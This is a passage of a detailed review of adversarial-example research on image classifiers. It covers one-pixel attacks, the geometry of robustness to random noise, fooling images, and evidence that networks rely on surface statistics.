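The winning wrong label had an average probability of 22.91%, so the network's confidence in it was low. That is still 229 times the 0.1% that each of the 1,000 classes would have in a uniform output, although Su and colleagues describe the output after the attack as nearly uniform. The search only tried to lower the true class's probability, so the result does not show how confident an attack aimed at one wrong class could have made the network.

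The result also changed between versions of the paper. In February 2018, Su and colleagues reported a success rate of 41.22% on 600 ImageNet validation images, with an average winning probability of 5.52%. In the final version, they warn that resizing or cropping the photographs can change both the network's accuracy and the attack's success rate. If resizing can change the outcome that much, many of the images the attack succeeded on probably had labels that were already easy to change.

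### Which labels turn into which

With ten classes and hundreds of successful attacks, Su and colleagues could count how often each wrong label appeared, which Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had not done. Changing one pixel often made a network label a cat as a dog but hardly ever as an automobile. Dog and cat were again a vulnerable pair on the original images. For most pairs, the number of changes from class A to class B was close to the number from B to A, as expected if images of both classes lay close to a shared boundary.

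Some pairs of classes were easier to attack in one direction than the other. On the original images, changing one pixel often made a ship pass for an airplane, but the reverse was rare. With Network-in-Network on the Kaggle images, ships were easy to turn into other classes, but the reverse was hard. The three researchers suggest that this depends on the shape of the decision boundary and on how close the images of each class lie to it. The asymmetries on the Kaggle images differed from network to network, so they probably come more from the individual networks than from the images.

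The swaps between cats and dogs would be expected whether the network recognises ears and muzzles or matches fur texture and the colours of living rooms, because the two animals share all of these. The swaps between ships and airplanes are more suggestive of a reliance on pixel statistics, because ships and airplanes have few parts in common but are both often photographed against a large expanse of blue. Su and colleagues did not test whether the background was responsible, which they could have done by comparing ships on blue water with ships in a grey harbour.

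### Were these images close to a boundary?

In April 2018 the technology site Hackaday responded to a video about the attack by arguing that it was less impressive than it seemed. Hackaday said that each pixel mattered because the images were only 32 pixels wide, and that the networks were unsure to begin with, so moving one from a marginal first choice to its second "shouldn't be all that hard". As evidence, it gave the networks' accuracy as around 68%, apparently confusing this with the attack's success rate. The true accuracies were 83% to 87%. The explanation might still be right, particularly for the Kaggle images, many of which were blurred or damaged.

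A direct test would sort the images by their margin before the attack and compare the success rates. Su and colleagues did not do this, so the evidence is indirect. Under softmax, the gap between two class scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A network that gives dog 55% and cat 45% has a gap of only 0.2, which a small change in the scores will close, while one that gives 99% and 1% has a gap of 4.6.

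The wrong label's final probability averaged 68% to 79% on the Kaggle images and 51% to 60% on the original images. The Kaggle figures were higher at least partly because that search was set to continue after the label changed, until the wrong class reached 90%. On the original images, the search stopped as soon as the wrong class overtook the right one. Neither set of figures shows the probabilities before the attack.

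One picture of a dog is harder to reconcile with Hackaday's account. For each of the nine other classes, a different one-pixel change made the network assign the picture to that class with a probability of nearly 100%. If the network had merely given dog and cat similar probabilities, one pixel would not have raised the probability of truck that high. Su and colleagues take this as a sign of how far such networks are from human recognition. The case is rare, however. In the Kaggle set, which includes this picture, one pixel could move an image into only 1.5 to 2.1 other classes on average.

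Explaining the attack's success by the images' closeness to a decision boundary also risks circularity, because any image that can be misclassified by changing one pixel is, by definition, one pixel away from a boundary. Closeness explains the result only if the network's margin was narrow for a separate reason, such as a blurred picture or an animal that people would also find ambiguous. Blur and damage can account for part of the Kaggle result. They are less plausible explanations for the original CIFAR-10 photographs, because the networks classified these correctly and changing a single pixel still caused errors on between a fifth and a third of them.

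Su and colleagues argue that the accumulation of many tiny changes, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, may not be necessary to explain why networks are so sensitive, because changing one pixel can cause an error. Accumulation is not needed to explain those one-pixel errors, but Goodfellow and colleagues were explaining errors caused by changes too small to see, so the one-pixel result does not count against their explanation.

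Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate from 68.71% to 86.53% on the Kaggle images, which gives some idea of the shape of these boundaries. In an early version of the paper, Su and colleagues conjectured that the region of images with a given label extends far in some single-pixel directions but is thin in others. A one-pixel change could then stay inside the region, while changing several pixels at once would cross its boundary. They did not measure the regions.

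### How one pixel's effect spreads through the layers

Two of the three returned to the problem in 2019, when Vargas and Su followed the effect of a changed pixel through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Each window of weights in a convolutional layer produces a grid of outputs called a feature map, with one number for each position in the image. Vargas and Su ran the original and the altered image through the network and compared the feature maps. At every position they took the largest difference over all the windows in the layer. As Vargas and Su wrote it in a 2020 version, the propagation map of layer i is

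PMᵢ = maxₖ |FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ(adv)|

where FMᵢ,ₖ is the feature map of window k for the original image and FMᵢ,ₖ(adv) is the map for the altered one. A second version of the measure takes the average over the windows instead of the maximum.

In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and widened from layer to layer. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, with differences close to the largest values that the unaltered image produced there. Some of this spread, which Vargas and Su call surprising, follows from the design of the network. If every layer uses windows three pixels wide, one pixel can influence a patch 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 33 after sixteen, which is wider than the image. Taking the maximum also makes the effect look larger, because one strongly affected window is enough to give a position a high value. The averaged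 maps showed that the difference was concentrated in a few windows.

The failed attacks are more informative because they show that a pixel's effect can spread through the network without changing the label. When Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel to a place where it did not alter the label, the effect sometimes faded to almost nothing by the last layer, as in one picture of a cat. In a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, but the label did not change. In a picture of an airplane, it spread in much the same way, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the size of the difference at each layer did not distinguish the two groups.

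A pixel's effect can therefore spread widely through the network without changing its answer. The airplane and the horse suggest that the result depends on which internal units the change affects and whether their outputs feed a rival class. The horse also bears on Hackaday's explanation, because the network classified it by a wide margin and was still extremely sensitive to one pixel. If nearly all the lost confidence went to one other class, that pixel reduced the gap between the two classes from 4.6 to less than 0.1.

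The successful changes clustered near the centre of the image, and the failed ones lay farther out. CIFAR-10 objects usually fill the middle of the picture, so this is some evidence that the important pixels lie on the object. But the pattern could also arise because pixels near the edge fall under fewer window positions and have fewer routes to the output. Separating the two explanations would require pictures with the object off to one side.

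Vargas and Su also tested how exact the position has to be by applying each successful change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels instead. It still worked in 33.1% of cases for LeNet and 31.3% for ResNet, far more often than at a random position. A weak spot is therefore usually larger than one pixel, though most of the moved changes failed.

They conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields, the patches of the image on which a unit's output depends, rather than individual pixels or units. This is reasonable because neighbouring pixels share most of their convolution windows, and the similar rates in two very different networks support it. But they go too far in claiming that a convolution gives the same result when the pixel moves within the patch, since the moved pixel is multiplied by a different weight. The clustering could also have a simpler cause. If the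 critical pixel is on a cat's eye or the edge of an ear, the pixel next to it often is too. Testing this would require marking the animals' parts by hand and counting how many of the vulnerable pixels fall on them.

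## Random pixel noise without a search, in networks and in people (from 2015)

Random changes to an image, made without searching for ones that work, rarely affect a network's answer unless they are very large or cover much of the picture. Most of this tolerance follows from geometry, so a network would have it whether it recognised ears or matched textures. Heavy noise is a better test of whether networks rely on recognisable features, because people can still recognise objects through it, while many networks could not.

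### Why a random change must be so much larger

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard gave an early theoretical account of how resisting random noise differs from resisting changes chosen to fool a classifier. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard quantified the difference. To flip the label given by a linear classifier with d input values, a random change has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that flips it. Length here is the square root of the sum of the change's squared entries.

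Let f(x) = w·x + b be the margin of the true class over one other class, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights.

1. A change r shifts the margin by w·r. The shortest change that brings the margin to zero points directly against w, and its length is D = f(x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.
2. A change of length t in a random direction shifts the margin by t‖w‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between that direction and w. Bringing the margin to zero therefore takes a length of t = D/|cos θ|, with the direction reversed if it points the wrong way.
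3. Turn the axes so that the first one lies along w. Then cos θ is the first of the d coordinates of a random direction of length 1. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cos θ is about 1/√d, which makes t about √d · D.

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 55. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the nearest misclassified image is at a distance of 0.23. The smallest change that causes an error, if spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about one step out of 255, which nobody would notice. A random change has to move each value by about 59 steps to cause an error. For a 224-by-224 photograph, with 150,528 values, the factor rises to 388.

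The same arithmetic explains why a few random pixels do so little. Suppose that every pixel is mid-grey, that all weights have the same size but random signs, and that the nearest error is again 0.23 away. An attacker can flip the label by giving each of nine randomly placed pixels its most damaging colour. If each pixel instead turns black or white at random, the effects partly cancel, and it takes about 217 pixels, or 21% of the image, before the typical shift matches the margin. Even then, only about one random draw in six flips the label, since half of the shifts strengthen the true class. The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so doubling the shift takes four times as many pixels.

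Fawzi and colleagues also proved a version for nonlinear classifiers, which holds if the boundary between two classes bends only slightly near the image. They tested it on LeNet and two VGG networks by letting an attacker choose the worst change within a random set of m independent directions. The theory predicts that this change must be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest change that fools the network. Averaged over 1,000 images per network, the measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction, even when m was only a hundredth of d. Fawzi and colleagues point out that an attacker with that much choice needs a change only ten times the shortest length. Even limited choice therefore removes most of the protection that randomness gives.

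The factor depends on how one measures the size of a change. Altering a few pixels is a sparse change, and for sparse noise Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, measured size as the total change over all values. For a linear classifier with randomly drawn weights, the factor is then about √(2d ln d), which is 222 for a CIFAR-10 image. It is larger because an attacker would put the whole change into the value with the heaviest weight, which random noise seldom hits. Their estimate closely matched measurements on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet photographs. But the noise only approximates a few black and white pixels, because it changes most values slightly and a few values a lot, and can push them outside the valid range.

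In another test, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels. Some photographs with many such pixels withstood more noise than the theory allows, and they suggest that this is because white pixels often belong to the background. If so, VGG-19 was less sensitive to the background than to the rest of the picture, but they did not check this by marking where the objects were.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

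The argument also works backwards, from the error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which adds to every value an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a linear classifier, this noise moves the image towards the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, the distance to the nearest error is

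D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the point is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that a gradient search could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most of these errors lay close to the predicted distance. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

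They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that assumes nothing about the classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, and any other shape brings the errors closer. A classifier that recognised pandas by their ears and eye patches would face the same limit if it made any errors in noise, so small changes that cause errors are weak evidence about which features a network uses. However, the theorem covers the noisy copies and not the original photograph, and the distance it gives does not limit how many pixels change.

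### What 2,000 random changes do to one image

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, counted how often random changes to an image altered a network's answer. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and looked for the smallest change along the gradient that flipped the network's answer for each image. Where they found one, they applied 2,000 random changes to the same image, each up to ten times as large as the gradient change. Of these, 83 (4.15%) made the network classify one picture of a cat as an aeroplane, and 4 (0.2%) made it classify one picture of an aeroplane as a cat.

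These rates overstate how often random changes work, because at least one had succeeded on each of the two pictures. Among the test images of cats and aeroplanes that were open to attack, about two thirds never changed label in 2,000 tries. The noise was also severe, moving each value in the cat picture by about 89 steps out of 255 and each value in the aeroplane picture by about 18, because Sutton and colleagues scaled it to the length of each picture's own attack. They also did not clip values outside the legal range, so noise that a real picture could contain might have flipped fewer labels.

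Even so, random noise succeeded far more often than it would have if the boundary were flat and at the attack's distance. In that case, it would have succeeded fewer than one in ten million times. Ford and colleagues' formula gives boundary distances of about 0.61 for the cat and 0.20 for the aeroplane, while the attacks had lengths of 1.94 and 0.39. The attack probably missed shorter routes because it tried only one direction per image, although a curved boundary could also explain the difference.

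Across whole test sets, the risk of a flip rises steeply with the size of the noise. For nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the median share of attackable images that flipped at least once in 2,000 tries was 0.17% when the noise was twice as long as the attack, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the attack flipped only 2.5% of attackable images for a ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG-19. The square-root argument predicts this lower rate for larger pictures.

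Sutton and colleagues also showed that, in a simplified model where typical images lie right against the boundary, random noise flips the classification of a steady share of them however many dimensions there are. With any fixed gap between the images and the boundary, that share shrinks towards zero as the dimensions increase. Random flips are rare, which suggests that most test images have some gap, even if it is small compared with what an attacker can overcome.

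In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) used larger photographs and changed individual pixels instead of adding noise everywhere. They picked pixels at random and replaced each with another pixel from a small square around it. Replacing as much as 1% of the pixels, about 900 in their 299-by-299 images, did not change the classification of a clean photograph.

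Replacing a pixel with a neighbouring one is a much milder change than inserting an extreme colour. In a patch of sky, a neighbouring pixel may differ by only a few steps out of 255, while a black one can differ by 200. The replacement removes the pixel's own information but rarely creates the sharp, isolated contrast that small windows of weights respond to. A network that passes this test can tolerate losing 1% of the pixels but may still fail when the same share is misleading.

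Prakash and colleagues developed the method as a defence, and about a tenth of that number of swaps restored the correct label for many attacked images. The random swaps disrupted the precise combinations of pixel values that the attacks depended on, but the evidence for the correct label remained. This would be expected if that evidence is spread over many pixels, as both an ear and a fur texture would be.

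### Salt-and-pepper noise and human vision

Salt-and-pepper noise turns a given share of an image's pixels, chosen at random, black or white. It is a random-pixel attack without the search, and it usually changes far more pixels. Noise on 10% of a 224-by-224 photograph changes about 5,000 pixels, 100 times the 50 that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed at once.

The most careful early comparison with people used similar noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs for a fifth of a second, each followed by a patterned image to cut short further processing, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or bottle. ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet classified images with the same distortions, and the researchers added up each network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes in each category.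 In the noise test, they changed the value of every pixel in a grey, low-contrast photograph by a random amount within a fixed range, which they call uniform noise. People were clearly more accurate than all three networks. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, found a similarly rapid decline in accuracy for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

ResNet-152 and people also made different kinds of errors under strong uniform noise. The network labelled nearly every image "bottle", while people spread their answers roughly evenly over the 16 categories. This suggests that the noise itself acted as evidence for "bottle", because a network that had lost only fine detail should confuse similar categories, such as dogs with cats and cars with trucks.

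The nonlinear step in a convolutional network could make it vulnerable to random noise. In a linear score, random specks mostly cancel because some raise the score and others lower it. But when negative outputs are set to zero, a window that responds to specks can add to the same internal signal wherever one occurs. Thousands of specks would then push the network in one direction, and the square-root argument would no longer apply. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

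They had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise in 2018, but informal comparisons led them to expect people to do about as well with it as with uniform noise. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann compared adults, networks and 146 children aged 4 to 15 on grey photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on 0%, 10%, 20% and 35% of the pixels. The experimenters told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. The study also tested a second, blur-like distortion.

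Children aged four to six already recognised distorted objects better than networks trained on the standard 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To avoid frustrating the children, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This somewhat favoured people, because it excluded pictures that people find hard but a network might not. But young children also get bored and distracted, which would have lowered their scores.

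AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and the ImageNet-trained ResNets scored poorly, but Huber and colleagues report that by 2022 some networks matched human accuracy on distorted images. Most of these had learned from far larger collections than the earlier networks, ranging from 14 million to 3.6 billion images. Vision transformers, a newer design, were more robust than standard networks even when both learned from ImageNet alone, but standard designs also became robust with enough data. Neural networks, including convolutional ones, therefore do not inherently fail under random noise.

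A network and a person can classify images equally accurately while relying on different features. A network trained on billions of pictures may already have been exposed to most kinds of damage, including grain, compression and bad lighting. Huber and colleagues estimated how many "images" children see and concluded that children need relatively little data to become robust. They take this as a sign that people and networks reach similar accuracy by different means.

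### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images and found that this helped only with the distortion in the training set. On that distortion, the networks outperformed people wherever there were human results to compare. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better on uniform noise than the 6.25% expected from guessing, and one trained on uniform noise did just as badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Even networks trained on eight distortions at once scored only 11% to 14% on whichever of these two kinds of noise their training had left out, while a network trained on the missing kind scored above 70%.

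Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look much alike to a person, because the outline of a dog shows through both. A network that had learned to find the outline should have coped with either, so the failure suggests that these networks had learned something about the noise instead. Salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels leaves the other 80% unchanged, so a network can learn to ignore pure black and white pixels and use the rest. Uniform noise changes every pixel. If this explanation is right, it is a clear case of relying on pixel statistics, but it concerns what the networks learned from training on noise and doesn't show which features a network learns from ordinary photographs.

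Other experiments found that the benefit of training on one kind of noise can carry over to other kinds. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of varying strength. They then tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Its "impulse noise" is salt-and-pepper noise. The accuracies below are averages over the five strengths.

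| Damage to the image | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Impulse noise, then JPEG compression | 34.7% | 37.7% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Reduced contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The first row contradicts a general rule that training on one kind of noise is useless against another. The two experiments used different networks, training images and noise, so comparing them does not show why their results differed. One plausible factor is that Ford and colleagues drew the noise strength from a continuous range starting at zero, so the network also trained on nearly clean images.

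The second row supports the sceptical reading more strongly than the results of Geirhos and colleagues do. The benchmark's published images are JPEG files, and the compression leaves slight traces that people find hard to spot. Those traces reduced the benefit of the training from 28 percentage points to 3. With the strongest Gaussian noise, they lowered the trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%. Each object's outline remained, so the network's gains must have depended heavily on the exact texture of the noise.

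Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, showed that this dependence is partly due to tuning. A ResNet-50 trained with carefully chosen strengths of Gaussian and speckle noise matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, including on kinds of damage absent from its training. Training against noise designed to be as harmful as possible improved its performance further. Better training can therefore avoid the failure that Geirhos and colleagues found and produce features that survive several kinds of damage.

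Training on random noise gives much less protection against an attacker who chooses the change. When training on CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues added a random amount, up to half the full range, to every value. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points in all nine pairs of classes for which they give results, and the share of correctly classified images open to attack rose in seven of them. Ford and colleagues, however, found that Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to small chosen changes, although adversarial training worked better.

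A controlled experiment suggests that noise training can do far more under ideal conditions. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used a visual task with a known true boundary between the classes and approximately unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When the researchers allowed only changes that produced images possible within the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and most of the remaining errors were on images close to the true boundary.

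A shortage of training images could explain why the same treatment did so little on CIFAR-10. One network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise overfitted, reaching 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

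## Evidence that networks use surface statistics (from 2014)

Noise experiments measure how much image damage a network can tolerate, but they give only indirect evidence of which information it uses. A more direct test removes one kind of information from an image, keeps another, and checks whether the network still gives the same label. The most extreme version removes the object. If a network confidently labels an image in which people can find no object, it can be confident without recognisable features, though it may still use them in photographs.

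### Static with a confident label

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015, first released in December 2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started with random static and searched for images that AlexNet or a LeNet trained on MNIST would label with high confidence. The search kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step it copied one of these images, randomly changed some of the copy's pixel values and ran it through the network. If the copy scored higher for any class than that class's current image, the copy replaced it.

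On MNIST, for each of the ten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static that LeNet labelled as that digit with a probability of at least 99.99%. ImageNet was harder: after 20,000 rounds, the median probability over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%.

Much of that difficulty arose because the search was too short. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original limit of about 8,000 tries per class and got a similar median for AlexNet, 25.89%. With 50,000 tries, the median rose to 99.91%. The longer search also reached 79.51% on ResNet-50 and 99.49% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, so these newer designs have the same weakness.

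Nguyen and colleagues also evolved regular patterns, using a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The ImageNet network's median confidence in its labels for these images was 88.11%, and many images had a visible connection to their label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Erasing some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. But red stitching is a recognisable feature of a baseball, so these patterns are weaker evidence of reliance on surface statistics than the static.

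Even the static is limited evidence of how networks classify photographs. These classifiers must assign probabilities that add up to 100% across their classes, with no option for "none of these", and they were not trained on static. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the boundaries learned in training divide up all possible images, including vast regions that contain no photographs. An image deep inside the "lion" region can therefore get a high probability without looking like a lion. This could happen even if the network recognised lions in photographs by their manes.

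Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a class for fooling images and retraining. On MNIST they did this repeatedly, but their search still found new images that fooled the fifteenth network. On ImageNet, retraining cut the network's median confidence on patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put into the new class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of program. It had learned to detect the program's style, which is a surface statistic.

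### A plain colour and a few pixels

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, simplified the image much further. Their sparse fooling images are a single colour except for at most k pixels, and all the colours are valid. These images are the closest match to the random-pixel question because a plain background has no object to damage, so any rise in a class's probability must come from the few pixels and their contrast with the background. Changing pixels in a photograph can both add evidence for a wrong class and damage the evidence for the right one.

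Kumano and colleagues chose the pixels with Su and colleagues' evolutionary method rather than at random, but allowed 1.5 million evaluations per image, compared with about 40,000 in the one-pixel attack. The table shows the average probability that each of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to the intended class when the pixels were on a black background.

| Network | Intended class | Plain black | 1 pixel | 5 pixels | 125 pixels |
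|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Airplane | 0% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| VGG16 | Dog | 0% | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | Airplane | 8% | 23% | 99% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | Dog | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

With five pixels on a black background, VGG16 reached 99% for all ten classes. On blue, however, even 125 pixels left it at 0% for automobile, dog, horse and truck. Kumano and colleagues think their search method caused these failures, because a second method that used gradients and changed more pixels did produce blue images classified as automobiles. The networks were fairly weak, with 80% accuracy on ordinary test images.

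Some labels needed no altered pixels. VGG16 gave a plain blue image a 95% probability of being an airplane and a plain red one 97%, while ResNet-50 gave a plain green one 99%. The red and green results look like arbitrary behaviour far from the training images, since the sky in airplane photographs could explain only the blue one.

Kumano and colleagues also proved that sparse fooling images exist under certain conditions. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let δᵢ be the intended class's weight for value i minus the other class's weight. Number the values so that δ₁ is the largest difference, δ₂ the next largest, and so on. On a black background, raising the first k values from 0 to the maximum R gives the intended class a lead of R(δ₁ + … + δₖ). Under softmax, a lead of ln(M/(1 − M)) corresponds to a probability of M, so a fooling image with at least that probability exists if

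R(δ₁ + … + δₖ) ≥ ln(M/(1 − M)).

For a probability of 90%, the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. If R is 255, the k differences need to add up to only 0.0086.

Kumano and colleagues consider this condition so mild that almost all linear classifiers meet it. That depends on how the classifier distributes its evidence. Suppose that making all 1,024 values of a grey image white gives one class a lead of 10, and that every value contributes equally. Five values then give a lead of only 0.05, far short of 2.2. The proof also leaves out the constant in each class's score, and it assumes an attacker who knows the weights, picks the best k positions and uses the most extreme legal values. (Kumano and colleagues state their condition as exact, but it considers only one background per classifier, and the opposite extreme sometimes works better. It guarantees that a fooling image exists when it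 holds, but does not exclude one when it fails.)

They proved similar results for a network with one hidden layer and for another nonlinear classifier, and inferred that more complex models are more vulnerable. In their experiments, however, the deepest of the three networks, ResNet-50, was the hardest to fool. None of the proofs estimates how many sets of k pixels would fool a classifier, so they do not establish how likely a single random change is to succeed.

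A comparison of small networks on MNIST points to max pooling as a possible mechanism. Max pooling, which many convolutional networks use, keeps only the largest output in each small patch and discards its exact position. With max pooling, five pixels could produce nearly any digit at close to 100% on black, grey or white backgrounds. Without it, the search succeeded for every digit on black but for few digits on grey or white. Kumano and colleagues suggest that max pooling lets a network detect certain local patterns without accounting for how they fit together.

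Some sparse fooling images also worked on other networks. Of the five-pixel images that ResNet-50 labelled with at least 90% probability, 45% had the same effect on VGG16. Kumano and colleagues suggest that the pixels may be non-robust features, which predict labels in ordinary images but can be reversed by a small change. The background could explain part of the overlap, since both networks gave plain grey an 81% probability of being a ship. One could test this fairly by putting the same number of random pixels on each background and counting how often both networks agreed.

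On ImageNet, five pixels almost never fooled ResNet-50, though a far longer search found a ten-pixel grey image that the network labelled "centipede" with 91% probability. Gupta and colleagues had more success with a random search that allowed more pixels. The search starts from a black image, randomly changes one of the three colour values of a random pixel, and keeps the change only if the target class becomes more probable. After 50,000 tries per class, the median probability of the target class was 98.02% for ResNet-50, with 1.25% of the pixels changed, and 99.61% for ViT-B/16, with 3.62% changed. The vision transformer, which has no max pooling, was the easiest network to fool, so max pooling cannot fully explain why these attacks work.

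The search kept hundreds of pixels in those images and discarded most of the changes it tried. The attack was harder when it started from random pixels than from black. Isolated pixels can therefore be strong evidence for a class when a search selects them and the image contains no competing object, but random pixels are not necessarily strong evidence.

### Photographs with altered frequencies

Experiments that keep the object but change the statistics around it are closer to ordinary classification. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) sought to explain why networks do so well on test images but fail on adversarial examples. They proposed that training and test photographs share surface statistics, which would let a network score well on both without learning what the objects are.

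To test this, Jo and Bengio used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to stripes one pixel wide. For CIFAR-10, one filter kept only the coarsest patterns, about 37% of the total. Another deleted a random tenth of the patterns, the same ones in every picture. Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the objects remained easy to recognise, but they did not measure human accuracy. They then trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version of the dataset, including the unfiltered one, and tested each network on all three. The table gives the error rates.

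| Training images | Ordinary test images | Coarse patterns only | Random tenth deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Coarse patterns only | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random tenth deleted | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three kinds | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The second row is the control. A network trained on coarse images misclassified only 7.07% of them, so the filter had left nearly all the information that classification needs. The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than three times as many errors on the same images, so it had learned to depend on fine detail that it didn't need. A deeper network with 92 layers did barely better, with an error rate of 25.75% in the same test. The effect was smaller on the house numbers of SVHN, where errors rose from 1.88% to 8.31%.

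Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface regularities "rather than higher-level abstract concepts", but their results support a more moderate conclusion. The network trained on ordinary photographs still classified 76.6% of the coarse images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, so it was also using information that survived the filter. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (2019) describes the finding this way, attributing the networks' success partly to the meaningful content of images and partly to surface statistics. Recognisable features may not account for all of the 76.6%, because the average colour and rough layout of a scene also survive the filter.

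Training on all three versions almost closed the gap. Jo and Bengio thought the network had more likely acquired a superficial tolerance of the three kinds of statistics than learned any concepts. This is plausible, because Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise did not help with another. But if a gap is evidence that networks use surface statistics, closing it should be at least some evidence that they don't. To support their interpretation, Jo and Bengio would have had to show that the retrained network failed on a fourth kind of filtering.

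Jo and Bengio's result also suggests why changing a single pixel might affect a network's answer. Changing one pixel of a 32-by-32 image by Δ adds a component of size Δ/32 to each of the 1,024 wave patterns, fine and coarse alike. Natural photographs have most of their strength in the coarse patterns, so the change disturbs the fine ones proportionally more, and the network trained on ordinary photographs depended on fine detail. Jo and Bengio did not test changed pixels, so this link is a hypothesis.

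### Labels from a twentieth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, hid most of each image and left the remaining pixels unchanged. They call it "overinterpretation" when a region with no meaningful content gives a network strong evidence for a class. On CIFAR-10, they masked pixels one at a time with the dataset's average colour, always choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until about 51 of the 1,024 pixels remained.

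Four people tried to classify 100 such images, with 5% of the pixels showing, and got 19.2% right on average. People classify about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table gives the accuracies of ResNet18, an 18-layer network.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen by the network | 94.8% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |
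| Chosen 5% | Chosen 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |
| Chosen 5% | Whole | 20.9% |

The second row shows that a network can reach its usual answer without a recognisable object. The third row shows that the choice of pixels matters a great deal, since the same network did no better than guessing when the pixels were chosen at random. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the masking procedure searches among them for a set that preserves the label. Like the search for sparse fooling images, it finds pixels that are sufficient for the network to give that label, but they may not be the ones that contributed most when the whole photograph was visible.

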